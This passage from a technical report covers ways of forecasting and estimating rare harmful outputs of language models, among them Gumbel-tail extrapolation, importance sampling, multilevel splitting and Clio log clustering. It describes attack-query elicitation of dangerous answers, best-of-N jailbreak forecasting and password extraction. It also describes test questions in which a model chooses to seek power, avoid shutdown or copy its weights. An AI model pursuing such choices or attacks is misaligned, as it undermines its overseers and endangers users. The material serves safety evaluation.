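The gap grows because scores rise slowly as queries become rarer, so a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in rarity. On the Gumbel line, a shift of δ in the score changes the frequency by a factor of exp(|a|δ), and here a is −5.7. At one in 10 million, the two curves are 0.5 apart in ψ, which corresponds to a factor of 17 in frequency on the line. The normal curve also gets steeper further out, so it doesn't reach a p of 16% until one query in 2.5 billion, which is 250 times rarer than one in 10 million.

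### Results for dangerous questions

The main experiments used 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained without refusals wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out the answer without containing it. Jones and colleagues then measured p for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

Anthropic's researchers measured the probability of a harmful response in three ways. The first needed the least compute. It was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. The second was the probability of a key word in that sentence, given the words before it. The third and most realistic was the share of sampled answers that contain the key word anywhere, which requires many answers per query.

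For worst-query risk, the researchers drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and made forecasts for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The table gives the average absolute error in base-10 logarithms, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The ranges for behaviour frequency cover the different test sizes.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
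| Behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude for worst-query risk is a factor of about 50, which is inaccurate by most standards. However, Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Increasing the test size from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the Gumbel-tail method's average error by 0.68, but the log-normal method's by only 0.08.

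The direction of the errors also matters because an underestimate gives false reassurance. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst query in 34% of cases, and the log-normal method did so in 72%.

Jones and colleagues forecast a behaviour's frequency only when the behaviour was too rare to expect in the test set. As the test set grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, the Gumbel-tail error fell slightly, but the log-normal error rose from 3.31 to 4.04. A likely reason is that a larger test set limits the comparison to rarer behaviours, which lie further into the tail, where the normal curve is less accurate. Averaging forecasts over many random test sets halved the Gumbel-tail error to about 0.38 but left the log-normal error at 3.45. Bad luck in the choice of test queries therefore explains much of the Gumbel-tail error but little of the log-normal error, which is consistent with the normal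 curve being wrong in the tail. A company normally has only one test set, so it cannot count on the averaged result.

The log-normal assumes a lighter tail than the Gumbel line, but it also takes its mean and standard deviation from typical queries, whereas the Gumbel line uses only the top ten scores. Some of the log-normal's disadvantage may therefore come from fitting the wrong part of the data. A normal curve fitted to the same ten scores would have isolated the effect of the tail's shape. The two-point example does isolate that effect, and the gaps in frequency are still enormous.

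### Misaligned choices and sampled answers

In a second set of experiments, without attackers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales, law and medicine. It also wrote 107 two-option questions in which one answer favoured gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model's own weights elsewhere. Here p is the probability that the model picks the misaligned answer under a given system prompt.

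Jones and colleagues forecast how often a system prompt would push p above 50%, using test sets in which none had. The Gumbel-tail forecasts had an error of 1.05, and the log-normal forecasts 4.10. Worst-query forecasts were much closer than in the chemistry and biology tests, with errors of 0.06 and 0.12. But when they averaged p over random groups of ten questions, or summarised it in two similar ways, the log-normal method had a slightly smaller error in plain probability (0.06 against 0.07). The Gumbel-tail method's advantage therefore depends on the score. They also caution that a model's choices in a synthetic quiz may not match what it does in open-ended work.

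Anthropic tested the forecasts on Claude 3.5 Haiku using the most realistic measure, sampled answers, with 10,000 queries per question. It sampled 100 answers per query, or 500 where harmful ones were very rare. The forecasts' average log error for the worst query was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the test. When p stayed below 50% in the test but exceeded it in deployment, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

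Sampling error also inflates the highest estimates. Among 1,000 queries with a true p of 1%, three or four will produce at least five harmful answers in 100 by chance and appear to have a p of 5% or more. The same error inflates the deployment figures used as the truth, so checking forecasts against them cannot reveal the problem. More sampling would reduce the error, but estimating a p of one in 10,000 to within about 30% takes 100,000 answers for a single query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a method that needs fewer answers because it constructs an unsafe version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. The method requires access to the model's weights and relies on a language-model judge that can make mistakes.

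Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts by using them to choose which of two models should write test queries, a cheap one that could write many or an expensive one that could write fewer. They chose the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

### What ten scores can show

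Ten scores are too few to establish that a tail is exponential. The standard error of a shape fitted to ten excesses is about 0.3 by the formula in the previous section, so the fit is compatible with anything from a tail with an upper limit to a very heavy one.

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, shows that estimates from even 100 excesses can be misleading. He scored the toxicity of four models' answers and tested whether adding noise to one model's inputs changed the shape of the tail. The estimated shape parameter rose by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts but by only 0.009 with 30,000. Every fit in the smaller experiment passed a standard goodness-of-fit test, so that test would not have caught the error. Zhou calculates that detecting a true difference of 0.1 in the shape parameter between two models takes at least 1,570 excesses from each.

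Zhou's results support one part of the Anthropic method, the use of a transformed score. Toxicity scores, like elicitation probabilities, lie between 0 and 1. When Zhou fitted them directly, the tails looked very heavy, with shape parameters of 0.9 to 1.2. After he transformed the scores with log(s/(1 − s)), the shape parameters were between −0.18 and 0, close to the exponential case of 0. For two of the four models, however, the confidence intervals were entirely below 0, which indicates tails lighter than exponential. The support is only indirect, because his transformation differs from ψ and toxicity is a different quantity from elicitation probability.

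Extreme value theory does not settle the choice between the two curves either. A normal distribution also belongs to the Gumbel family, because its tail looks increasingly exponential over any fixed number of tenfold steps. But this happens slowly, and the curve still bends noticeably at the scale of a 1,000-query test, so extrapolating with a straight line can be wrong even if the theory holds.

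### Tests on real prompts

The closest independent test is Schwarzer and Niekum's *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026). They point out that the straight-line forecast requires the tail to stay exponential up to the deployment size and the test set to include the kinds of query that will score highest in deployment. They then separate the forecast's error into parts.

Some of the upward bias in the forecasts would exist even if the tail were perfectly exponential. The method places the highest test score at about one in m, but the highest of m scores is on average rarer than that, so the fitted line rises too fast. The direction of the regression adds to the bias. For a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast equals the worst score expected from 4.6 times as many queries. This bias helps explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated the worst query about twice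 as often as they underestimated it, and why their overestimates grew with the length of the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove the bias for an exponential tail, but the random error remains.

The forecast tends to be too high when the tail is lighter than exponential and too low when it is heavier. It can also be far too low when the test misses a rare kind of query. For example, if one query in 10,000 uses a trick that works half the time, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of them. The ten highest scores then come only from other kinds of queries, so no curve fitted to them can predict the effect of the trick.

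Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on prompts from WildChat. They used five scores, including the answer's length, toxicity and average surprisal, and made forecasts for 50,000 records from 5,000. The forecasts were too high on average for four of the scores. One of those four was the probability that a small model begins its answer with an offensive word. When the deployment was always ten times larger than the test, the average forecast for this score was too low from 1,000 test prompts, nearly right from 5,000 and too high from 25,000.

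They then computed a similar offensive-word score for eleven models, using 85,601 prompts that WildChat marks as toxic. For every model, the median forecast from only 44 test prompts was too low at one or more deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true highest probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast, with no consistent trend as models got larger. Jones and colleagues never used a test as small as 44 prompts, and choosing the worst size for each model exaggerates the typical error. Still, these were real prompts, and the errors understated the risk.

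Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same synthetic source, so they did not test how forecasts perform when users start asking different things. Schwarzer and Niekum tested such a change in a game where prompts try to extract a password. When the test contained only the mildest family of prompts and the deployment contained the others, the typical forecast error rose from 1.8 to 3.7 orders of magnitude, and 67 of 70 forecasts were too low. They also prove that two sources of queries can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount far enough into the tail. A company therefore cannot rule out such errors by checking that its test queries resemble last month's traffic.

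They address this by fine-tuning the model until the forecast fits it. In the password game, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60, and a gentler version reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on toxic WildChat prompts. Their training experiments used no model above 8 billion parameters. They warn that training a model against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer.

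Anthropic tested its forecasts on deployments at most three orders of magnitude larger than the test set. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six, and the two tables above show the curves moving further apart at each step, although Jones and colleagues think that forecasting billions of queries requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. Simulating a deployment directly avoids the extrapolation but yields too little data on very rare behaviours. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how common a behaviour is under realistic prompts, loses resolution in such cases.

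### Power laws in repeated sampling

Rival forecasts cover repeated attempts at the same prompts. The chance that k independent attempts at a single prompt all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially, but earlier studies found that the average failure rate over a set of prompts falls much more slowly. The negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is close to the average failure rate once most prompts succeed, falls as a power of k.

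*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) traced this to how p varies across prompts. Suppose p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For a prompt with a p of 50%, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is about 1 in 10³⁰. Averaged over all prompts, however, the chance that k attempts all fail is 1/(k + 1), or about 1% for 100 attempts. Almost all of that 1% comes from prompts whose p is close to 0.

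Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of p near 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), and that under mild conditions the converse also holds. They checked the explanation on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. It also accounts for an exception, Llama 3 8B, which improved faster than any power law. That model complied with every request within the number of attempts allowed, so no group of highly resistant prompts slowed the average down.

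This power law describes repeated attempts on a fixed set of prompts, where the prompts with the lowest p determine the results. The Anthropic power law instead concerns the worst query in a large deployment, which has the highest p. Because the two laws depend on opposite ends of the same distribution, evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

Neither law applies directly when the model answers n fresh queries once each. The expected chance of no harmful answer is then (1 − p̄)ⁿ, where p̄ is the average elicitation probability, and it falls exponentially with n. This average is hard to measure. If the Gumbel line from the worked example held for all queries, about 90% of p̄ would come from queries rarer than one in 1,000. A million queries would then have about a 74% chance of producing at least one harmful answer, even though the worst query's elicitation probability would be only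 about 6.5%.

To forecast success after many attempts, Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the success rates of individual prompts instead of fitting a line to the average. On simulated data, this reduced the error in the exponent by about a factor of ten. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier paper, found that its fitting method gave too much weight to very low success rates (*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, 2025). They model the counts of successes and failures directly, with a beta distribution for the success rates, and make more attempts on the prompts that succeed least often.

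*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of model to forecast attack success after 1,000 attempts per request from the results of 100. The average error was 1.66, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. In the paper's formula, the share of requests that still fail shrinks by a factor of (n/N)^α when the number of attempts rises from n to N. With an α of 0.4, a share of 40% after 100 attempts would fall to 16% after 1,000. These forecasts suit a company worried about users who retry known requests. They don't replace a forecast for queries nobody has seen, because they extrapolate only tenfold and Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted values may change with the set of requests.

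### The highest score as a live monitor

Jones and colleagues suggest that a company could also track the highest elicitation probability during deployment, as a measure of how close the model has come to harmful behaviour. The company could then forecast how much longer the deployment could continue at low risk. They did not test this. The score would be useful because it can pick out a query that got a harmless answer by luck, whereas the detectors described so far mostly assess what happened. The company could also use live data to refit the line as usage changes.

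Deciding how long to continue is the weaker half of the proposal. Suppose the company in the worked example receives a million queries a day and wants to stop before any query reaches a p of 10%. It would have less than three days according to the Gumbel line, but more than five months according to the normal curve. The company could not quickly tell which curve is right by watching the highest score. After 100,000 queries, the Gumbel line predicts a highest p of 1.7%, but even if the line is exactly correct, there is a 90% chance that the observed value will fall anywhere from 0.7% to 9%. The normal curve predicts 0.7%, which is at the edge of that range.

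The highest score recorded rises with traffic even if the model doesn't change, so an alarm with a fixed threshold would eventually go off in any large deployment. A single measurement error can set the maximum, and the maximum doesn't fall after the company fixes the model. Comparing each week's top ten or top hundred scores with the forecast for that week's volume would be more stable.

Each behaviour also needs its own score, and someone has to define the behaviour in advance. To catch the wrong paracetamol dose from the start of this report, a company would have to think of that error and then compute its probability for every question about children's medicines. A single pass per query might be practical for a few fixed sentences. Sampling 100 answers to every query would take about 100 times as much computation, so a company would probably do it only for queries already selected by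 a detector that needs less computation.

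## Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Anthropic's forecasts start from probabilities that researchers can measure by sampling, but some outputs are so rare that a company could sample for months without seeing one. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study a simplified version of this problem. They draw a random input from a known distribution and let a small language model pick the next token. They try to estimate the chance that it picks one particular token, when that chance is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

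In this section, a record is one input and the token that follows it. The model always picks the token with the highest logit, the raw score it gives each possible next token, so the same input leads to the same token. All the randomness comes from the input, whereas an elicitation probability describes random answers to a fixed prompt.

Each estimation method is limited to about 65,000 (2¹⁶) runs of the model. With plain sampling, a token with a probability of one in a million has a 94% chance of never appearing in that many runs, and a one-in-a-billion token has a 99.993% chance. If a token never appears, its estimated probability is zero, whether the true probability is one in a million or one in 10²⁰. If it appears once, the estimate is one in 65,000, which is about 15,000 times too high for a one-in-a-billion token.

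### Searching for inputs

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the target token is much more common, and then corrects for the change. Each sampled input x that triggers the token counts for p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability in the original distribution and q(x) is its probability in the new one. Every other input counts for 0, and the estimate is the average of these numbers.

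Suppose a model picks the token only when two particular words fill the first two places of the input, and each word independently appears in its place once in 1,000 inputs. The true probability is one in a million. If a researcher makes each word appear half the time, a quarter of the inputs trigger the token, and each of those gets a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or 4 in a million. The average over all sampled inputs is one in a million, which matches the true probability.

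The estimate is right on average if the new distribution can produce every triggering input, but a single run can still be badly wrong. Suppose a second, equally rare pair of words that the researcher doesn't know about also triggers the token, doubling the true probability. The new distribution produces this pair only once in about 4 million inputs, and that one input would be weighted as about 4 inputs. Nearly every run of 65,000 inputs will miss it and give an estimate of half the true value.

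Wu and Hilton test two ways of choosing the new distribution. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses the model's gradients to estimate how much each possible input token raises the target's logit, and gives higher probability to tokens that raise it more. It treats each position separately, so it can fail if the target has the highest logit only when, for example, the last two input tokens match. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and visiting inputs more often when they give the target a high logit. It proposes changes using a method adapted from the program Zou and colleagues used to generate gibberish attack strings.

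### Extrapolating from internal states

Both methods fail if they can't find an input that triggers the token. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code made by scrambling the input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is infeasible, but estimating the hash's probability is easy because hashes behave like random numbers. Activation extrapolation methods try to use this kind of regularity. They fit a distribution to the model's internal states or logits on ordinary inputs and calculate how often that distribution would produce the token.

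The simplest of these methods, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), measures how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on each input and assumes that this shortfall is normally distributed. If the shortfall has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2, the target has the highest logit only when the shortfall drops to zero, six standard deviations below the mean. The probability of this is one in a billion under the normal distribution, but it would be one in 1,900 under a t(4) distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. A generalized Pareto fit would relax the normal-tail assumption. Wu and Hilton use GLD only as a baseline.

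Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) works with the list of 512 numbers from which the model calculates its logits:

1. Run the model on 65,536 ordinary inputs and record this internal state for each.
2. Whiten the states, which means shifting, rotating and rescaling them so that every number has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and no two are correlated.
3. Find the shortest whitened state that would make the model pick the target. If the states were normally distributed, this would be the most probable state with that result.
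4. Split every recorded state into a, the part that lies along the direction of the shortest state, and b, everything else.
5. Combine every a with every b, and take the share of combinations that would make the model pick the target.

This turns 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. For each b, the values of a that work form a single interval, so QLD can sort the recorded values and quickly count those inside the interval instead of checking every synthetic state.

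QLD helps most when a and b contribute equally to the outcome. If both are normally distributed and the token has a one-in-a-billion probability, Wu and Hilton's formulas imply that QLD would need about 32,000 states when the contributions are equal and 100,000 when b counts twice as much as a. If only a matters, QLD would need a billion states, which is no better than plain sampling.

QLD also assumes that a and b are independent, because it pairs values from different inputs. Whitening guarantees only that they are uncorrelated.

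### The ranking in 2024

Wu and Hilton tested the methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The eight input distributions included hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code, capital letters after "She screamed", and English and Spanish words. They drew the tokens independently, so the English inputs are jumbles of words. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution, then chose up to 256 target tokens per distribution. They developed the methods on four of the distributions and got similar results on the other four.

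The table shows the typical factor by which an estimate missed the true probability, calculated from the average squared errors on a logarithmic scale. The first row uses the same best guess for every token and stands in for plain sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| GLD | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| QLD | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| ITGIS | 4 | 6 | 7 |
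| MHIS | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Importance sampling did best overall, and assuming a normal tail was barely better than guessing. ITGIS did better on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. But on Spanish words, MHIS did worse than QLD at every model size.

These factors make the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which also replaced any estimates of zero. Someone estimating the probability of a new rare output would not have this curve.

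With many more samples, QLD improved but then levelled off at a larger error than importance sampling, so the remaining error came mainly from the independence assumption. Wu and Hilton still thought activation methods were worth developing, partly because a company could train a model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output without first finding an input that causes it. Hilton later worked on *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), whose method passes summary statistics such as means and variances through a network layer by layer and draws no samples. The method beats sampling, but this result is for simple networks with random weights.

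### Heavy tails and multilevel splitting

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) argue that heavy tails undermine QLD's independence assumption. A language model's internal states contain outliers, and whitening can leave this structure in place, so two uncorrelated quantities can still be extreme on the same inputs.

Suppose a and b are both extreme on one input in 1,000 and ordinary on the rest, and the four combinations of extremely high and extremely low are equally likely. If the model picks the target only when both are extremely high, the true probability is one in 4,000, but treating a and b as independent gives one in 4 million. If the model instead needs an extremely high a and an ordinary b, the target never appears, but QLD would estimate its probability at about one in 2,000. QLD can err in either direction, but in Parulekar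 and Liu's tests its estimates were mostly too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

Their alternative adapts multilevel splitting, a method from physics that turns one rare event into a series of commoner ones. It gives every internal state a margin, the target's logit minus the highest other logit. The target wins when the margin reaches 0. For a rising series of levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to Lₖ, just below 0:

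P(margin ≥ 0) = P(margin ≥ L₁) × P(margin ≥ L₂ | margin ≥ L₁) × … × P(margin ≥ 0 | margin ≥ Lₖ)

The method starts with 2,000 states and sets the first level so that 40% of them pass. It discards the rest and copies the survivors until there are 2,000 again. It then moves each copy through 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level. Without these moves, no copy could get further than the best original state. The process repeats until the level reaches 0. The margins below are invented.

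| Level | Margin required | Share that passes | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | 40% | 0.4 |
| 2 | −7.5 | 40% | 0.16 |
| 3 | −6.4 | 40% | 0.064 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 22 | −0.1 | 40% | 1.8 in a billion |
| 23 | 0 | 57% | 1 in a billion |

Each step involves only events with a probability of at least 40%. If the moves made the copies fully independent, the random error of the final estimate would be only about 13%.

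However, the moves need a probability model of the internal states (a prior), and the final estimate describes the tail of that model. Parulekar and Liu use a Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom for each whitened coordinate. In a check on 12 target tokens for the hexadecimal inputs, the share of estimates at least 1,000 times too low was 0% with 3 degrees of freedom, 8% with 5, 50% with 10 and 92% with a normal distribution. The choice made little difference for the other two input distributions. As published, the algorithm also gives the heavier-tailed priors a larger variance, which is 5/3 at 5 degrees of freedom compared with 1 for the whitened states. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the larger variance.

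The prior also treats the coordinates as independent, so the new method still makes a version of QLD's assumption, as Parulekar and Liu acknowledge. A prior whose coordinates share a joint tail removed the remaining failures on hexadecimal inputs, but only one of the 12 tokens (8%) had still been failing. Like QLD, the method can also count an extreme internal state that no actual input would produce.

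### How the penalty changes the ranking

Wu and Hilton scored estimates mainly with the Itakura–Saito loss, which penalises an estimate that is ten times too low almost five times as much as one that is ten times too high. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, which is why they needed the fitted curve. Parulekar and Liu replace it with what they call the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. If m is the estimate divided by the true probability, the basic version is

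loss(m) = ∫ (u − 1) u^(−α) du, from u = 1 to u = m

The loss is 0 for a perfect estimate and doesn't depend on how rare the token is. When the parameter α is 1.5, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor get equal penalties. A higher α penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, and a lower α does the reverse. Setting α to 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. The full version adds a small constant ε to u·p (where p is the true probability) in the weighting, so that an estimate of zero gets a large but finite penalty. It can also give extra weight to the rarest tokens.

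The value of α can change which estimator looks better. In a hypothetical example, one estimator is always 30 times too high, while another is exactly right for 19 tokens in 20 and 1,000 times too low for the remaining token.

| α | Loss if 10 times too low | Loss if 10 times too high | Cautious estimator | Erratic estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 0.3 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 7.3 | 3.0 |
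| 2 | 6.7 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 49.6 |

The erratic estimator ranks far ahead when overestimates are penalized more heavily and far behind when underestimates are. Parulekar and Liu found a similar reversal between splitting and QLD. They reused Wu and Hilton's models, input distributions and true probabilities, but scored the raw estimates without a fitted curve. Each cell below gives the average loss at α = 1.5, then at α = 2.

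| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 17 / 670 | 51 / 20,500 | 28 / 4,500 |
| QLD | 67 / 8 | 54 / 2,000 | 47 / 860 |
| ITGIS | 225 / 84,000 | 443 / 338,000 | 707 / 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456 / 312,000 | 453 / 285,000 | 380 / 279,000 |

When overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, splitting has a lower average loss than QLD on the one- and four-layer models and about the same loss on the two-layer model. The two-layer result is close because of the hexadecimal inputs. Without them, splitting's average loss on that model would be 19 and QLD's 52. At an α of 2, QLD has the lower loss on all three models because it rarely underestimates by much, while splitting sometimes does. A company worried about missing a catastrophic output might therefore prefer QLD, even though it does worse under equal penalties. If a high estimate would trigger a costly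 investigation, QLD's upward bias is a reason to avoid it.

Importance sampling drops from first place in 2024 to last, largely because its raw estimates are often zero. The size of its loss depends on the constant ε, which sets the penalty for a zero estimate. Parulekar and Liu also corrected a bug in the public QLD code, which improved QLD's results. The two rankings therefore differ partly because of scoring and implementation.

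The true probabilities are uncertain too. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its estimated probability has a standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest hits, splitting no longer beat QLD consistently under equal penalties. When tokens were grouped by rarity, splitting had the lower loss on every model in every group rarer than about one in 2 million, but QLD did better for more common tokens on the two- and four-layer models.

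Splitting also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each token. Repeating a run doesn't reveal its errors, because repeated estimates for the same token barely differ, even when they are far from the true value.

### Whole responses

A one-token output is an artificial target, since a company worried about a specific token could block it. Newer methods estimate the probability of a whole response to a fixed prompt when tokens are sampled randomly, as usual.

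*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* shows how much a single answer per prompt can miss. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most probable token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when 10,000 random answers were sampled per request. The paper creates the unsafe model mentioned earlier by adding a vector to the original model's internal states, then reweights the unsafe model's answers as in importance sampling. For probabilities around one in 10,000, this needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. The paper also finds that innocent rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording can be far off for another.

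Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, reach much rarer outputs by adjusting the model's weights. A yes-or-no definition of the event gives no guidance until the event happens, so they train towards a score that rises as the event becomes more likely. If the event is that an agent gains elevated permissions and then deletes data, the score could reward the delete command alone. On one family of events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than plain sampling, even counting training. They verified it on models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. The method has the same weakness as the example with two pairs of words, because training can favour one route to the event and neglect others.

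Splitting also works on text. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause a batch of half-written responses at intervals, copy those that seem likely to reach the event and drop some of the others. Each response carries a share of the total probability. At every pause, the method groups responses with similar prospects and divides each group's combined share equally among the responses that continue from it, so dropping a response loses no probability. A poor guess about which responses are promising makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. All the text comes from the original model, so the method needs no prior for the model's internal states.

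### From estimates to log searches

The results of Wu and Hilton and of Parulekar and Liu come from models with at most four layers that deterministically choose a single token, given inputs from a known distribution. Real logs differ in all of these respects. For the activation methods, the input distribution may be the easiest part to replace, because they need only a sample of inputs, which a log already contains. The importance-sampling methods ITGIS and MHIS also need the exact probability of every input, which nobody knows for real users.

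Defining the harmful output is harder. Wu and Hilton suggest that a second model's verdict could define the event, such as whether GPT-4 finds a bug in code a model has written. But QLD relies on knowing exactly which internal states produce the target, and a verdict on a long response gives no simple rule for identifying them. Whether a paracetamol dose is wrong, for example, depends on the whole answer and the question before it.

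A company would also have to test its estimator without knowing the true probabilities. It could test it on outputs common enough to measure by plain sampling, as Parulekar and Liu did when they chose their prior, but the method that does best on those outputs may not do best on rarer ones. In their breakdown by rarity for the four-layer model, QLD did better on tokens with probabilities above one in 2 million, while splitting did better on rarer tokens.

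Even a good estimate may be too imprecise to show whether a search is complete. Suppose a company estimates that one reply in 100,000 is harmful, so it expects ten in the million-record log, and its search finds three. The best method's typical error on the four-layer model in 2024 was a factor of five. If the company's estimate could be that far off, the true number could plausibly be from 2 to 50, and the three replies found could be nearly all of the harmful ones or a small fraction of them.

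The examples that some methods generate may be more useful for searching a log than the estimate. QLD produces only a number, but importance sampling over inputs finds inputs that trigger the rare output, and the whole-response methods generate harmful answers. Reviewers could search the log for records similar to these examples, but they would find only the kinds of harm that the method had already found.

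## Clustering and targeted sampling of chat logs

To look for harms it has not thought of, a company can sort its logged conversations into groups of similar ones and read a description of each group. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, which Anthropic built for conversations with its Claude models. In this section, a record is one whole conversation.

### How Clio groups conversations

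Clio works in six steps:

1. A small language model writes a short summary of each conversation, usually of what the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
2. An embedding model turns each summary into a list of numbers (an embedding), so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A standard algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k clusters. It assigns each embedding to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. The analyst chooses k, which can be many thousands.
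4. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. A larger model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining cluster and writes a title and description. Another check removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.
6. Clio groups the clusters into broader ones, and analysts browse the result as a map or a tree.

One WildChat user wanted a caption for a video about small-business marketing. In a test, Clio put the conversation in a cluster about social media captions, which was part of a larger cluster about social media content, which was in turn part of one about digital marketing. With this hierarchy, an analyst could start with a few dozen broad topics and work down to thousands of narrow ones.

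### Accuracy and cost

To test the grouping, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio formed its own small clusters and then assigned each one to a topic. It placed 94% of the conversations in the correct topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, with 18 kinds of harmful or unethical requests, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute some of the drop to Claude's reluctance to write good examples of harmful conversations, and some to overlap between categories. The topics in these tests averaged about a thousand conversations each, so the results don't show how well Clio would separate a topic with only five.

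Staff also checked 200 real conversations, half of them flagged as potentially harmful, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main failures came from long conversations about several things, where the summary left out some requests but usually kept the more harmful ones. In a separate check of the clusters, about 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in their assigned cluster.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, or about $490 for the million-record log. Writing the summaries accounts for over 90% of this. The estimate assumes 1,000 tokens per conversation. By the same arithmetic, summarising a 50,000-token agent run would cost about 28 times as much.

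### Coordinated accounts and classifier errors

Clio was most useful for finding misuse that looks harmless in any single conversation. It found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. Another cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that all used the same complicated prompt. A third investigation exposed accounts reselling access to Claude. Several of these schemes varied their wording enough to evade simple text matching, but the summaries of their conversations were still similar.

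Anthropic also ran Clio when it thought surprises were likely, such as after releasing a model that could operate a computer and before the 2024 US elections. Authorised staff read the suspicious conversations before taking action, because a cluster can include innocent users.

Clusters can also reveal the mistakes of other detectors. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71. Clusters with many flags but low ratings pointed to false alarms, such as job applications, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. The classifiers also appeared to miss concerning conversations in clusters with high ratings but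 few flags. They often missed translations of explicit material, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes.

This comparison assumes that Claude's ratings are correct. They agreed well with human ratings on the 200 conversations checked (a rank correlation of 0.84), but if Claude and the classifiers miss the same harm, the cluster looks harmless on both measures.

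### Why a single extreme record disappears

The minimum cluster size protects privacy by hiding anything that only a few people do. Tamkin and colleagues don't give the number in their main description, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's output, gives a cluster of fewer than 50 conversations as an example of one too small to keep. With that minimum, a behaviour found in fewer than one in 20,000 conversations could not have a visible cluster of its own in the million-record log. The minimum number of accounts would also hide abuse that one person repeated 500 times.

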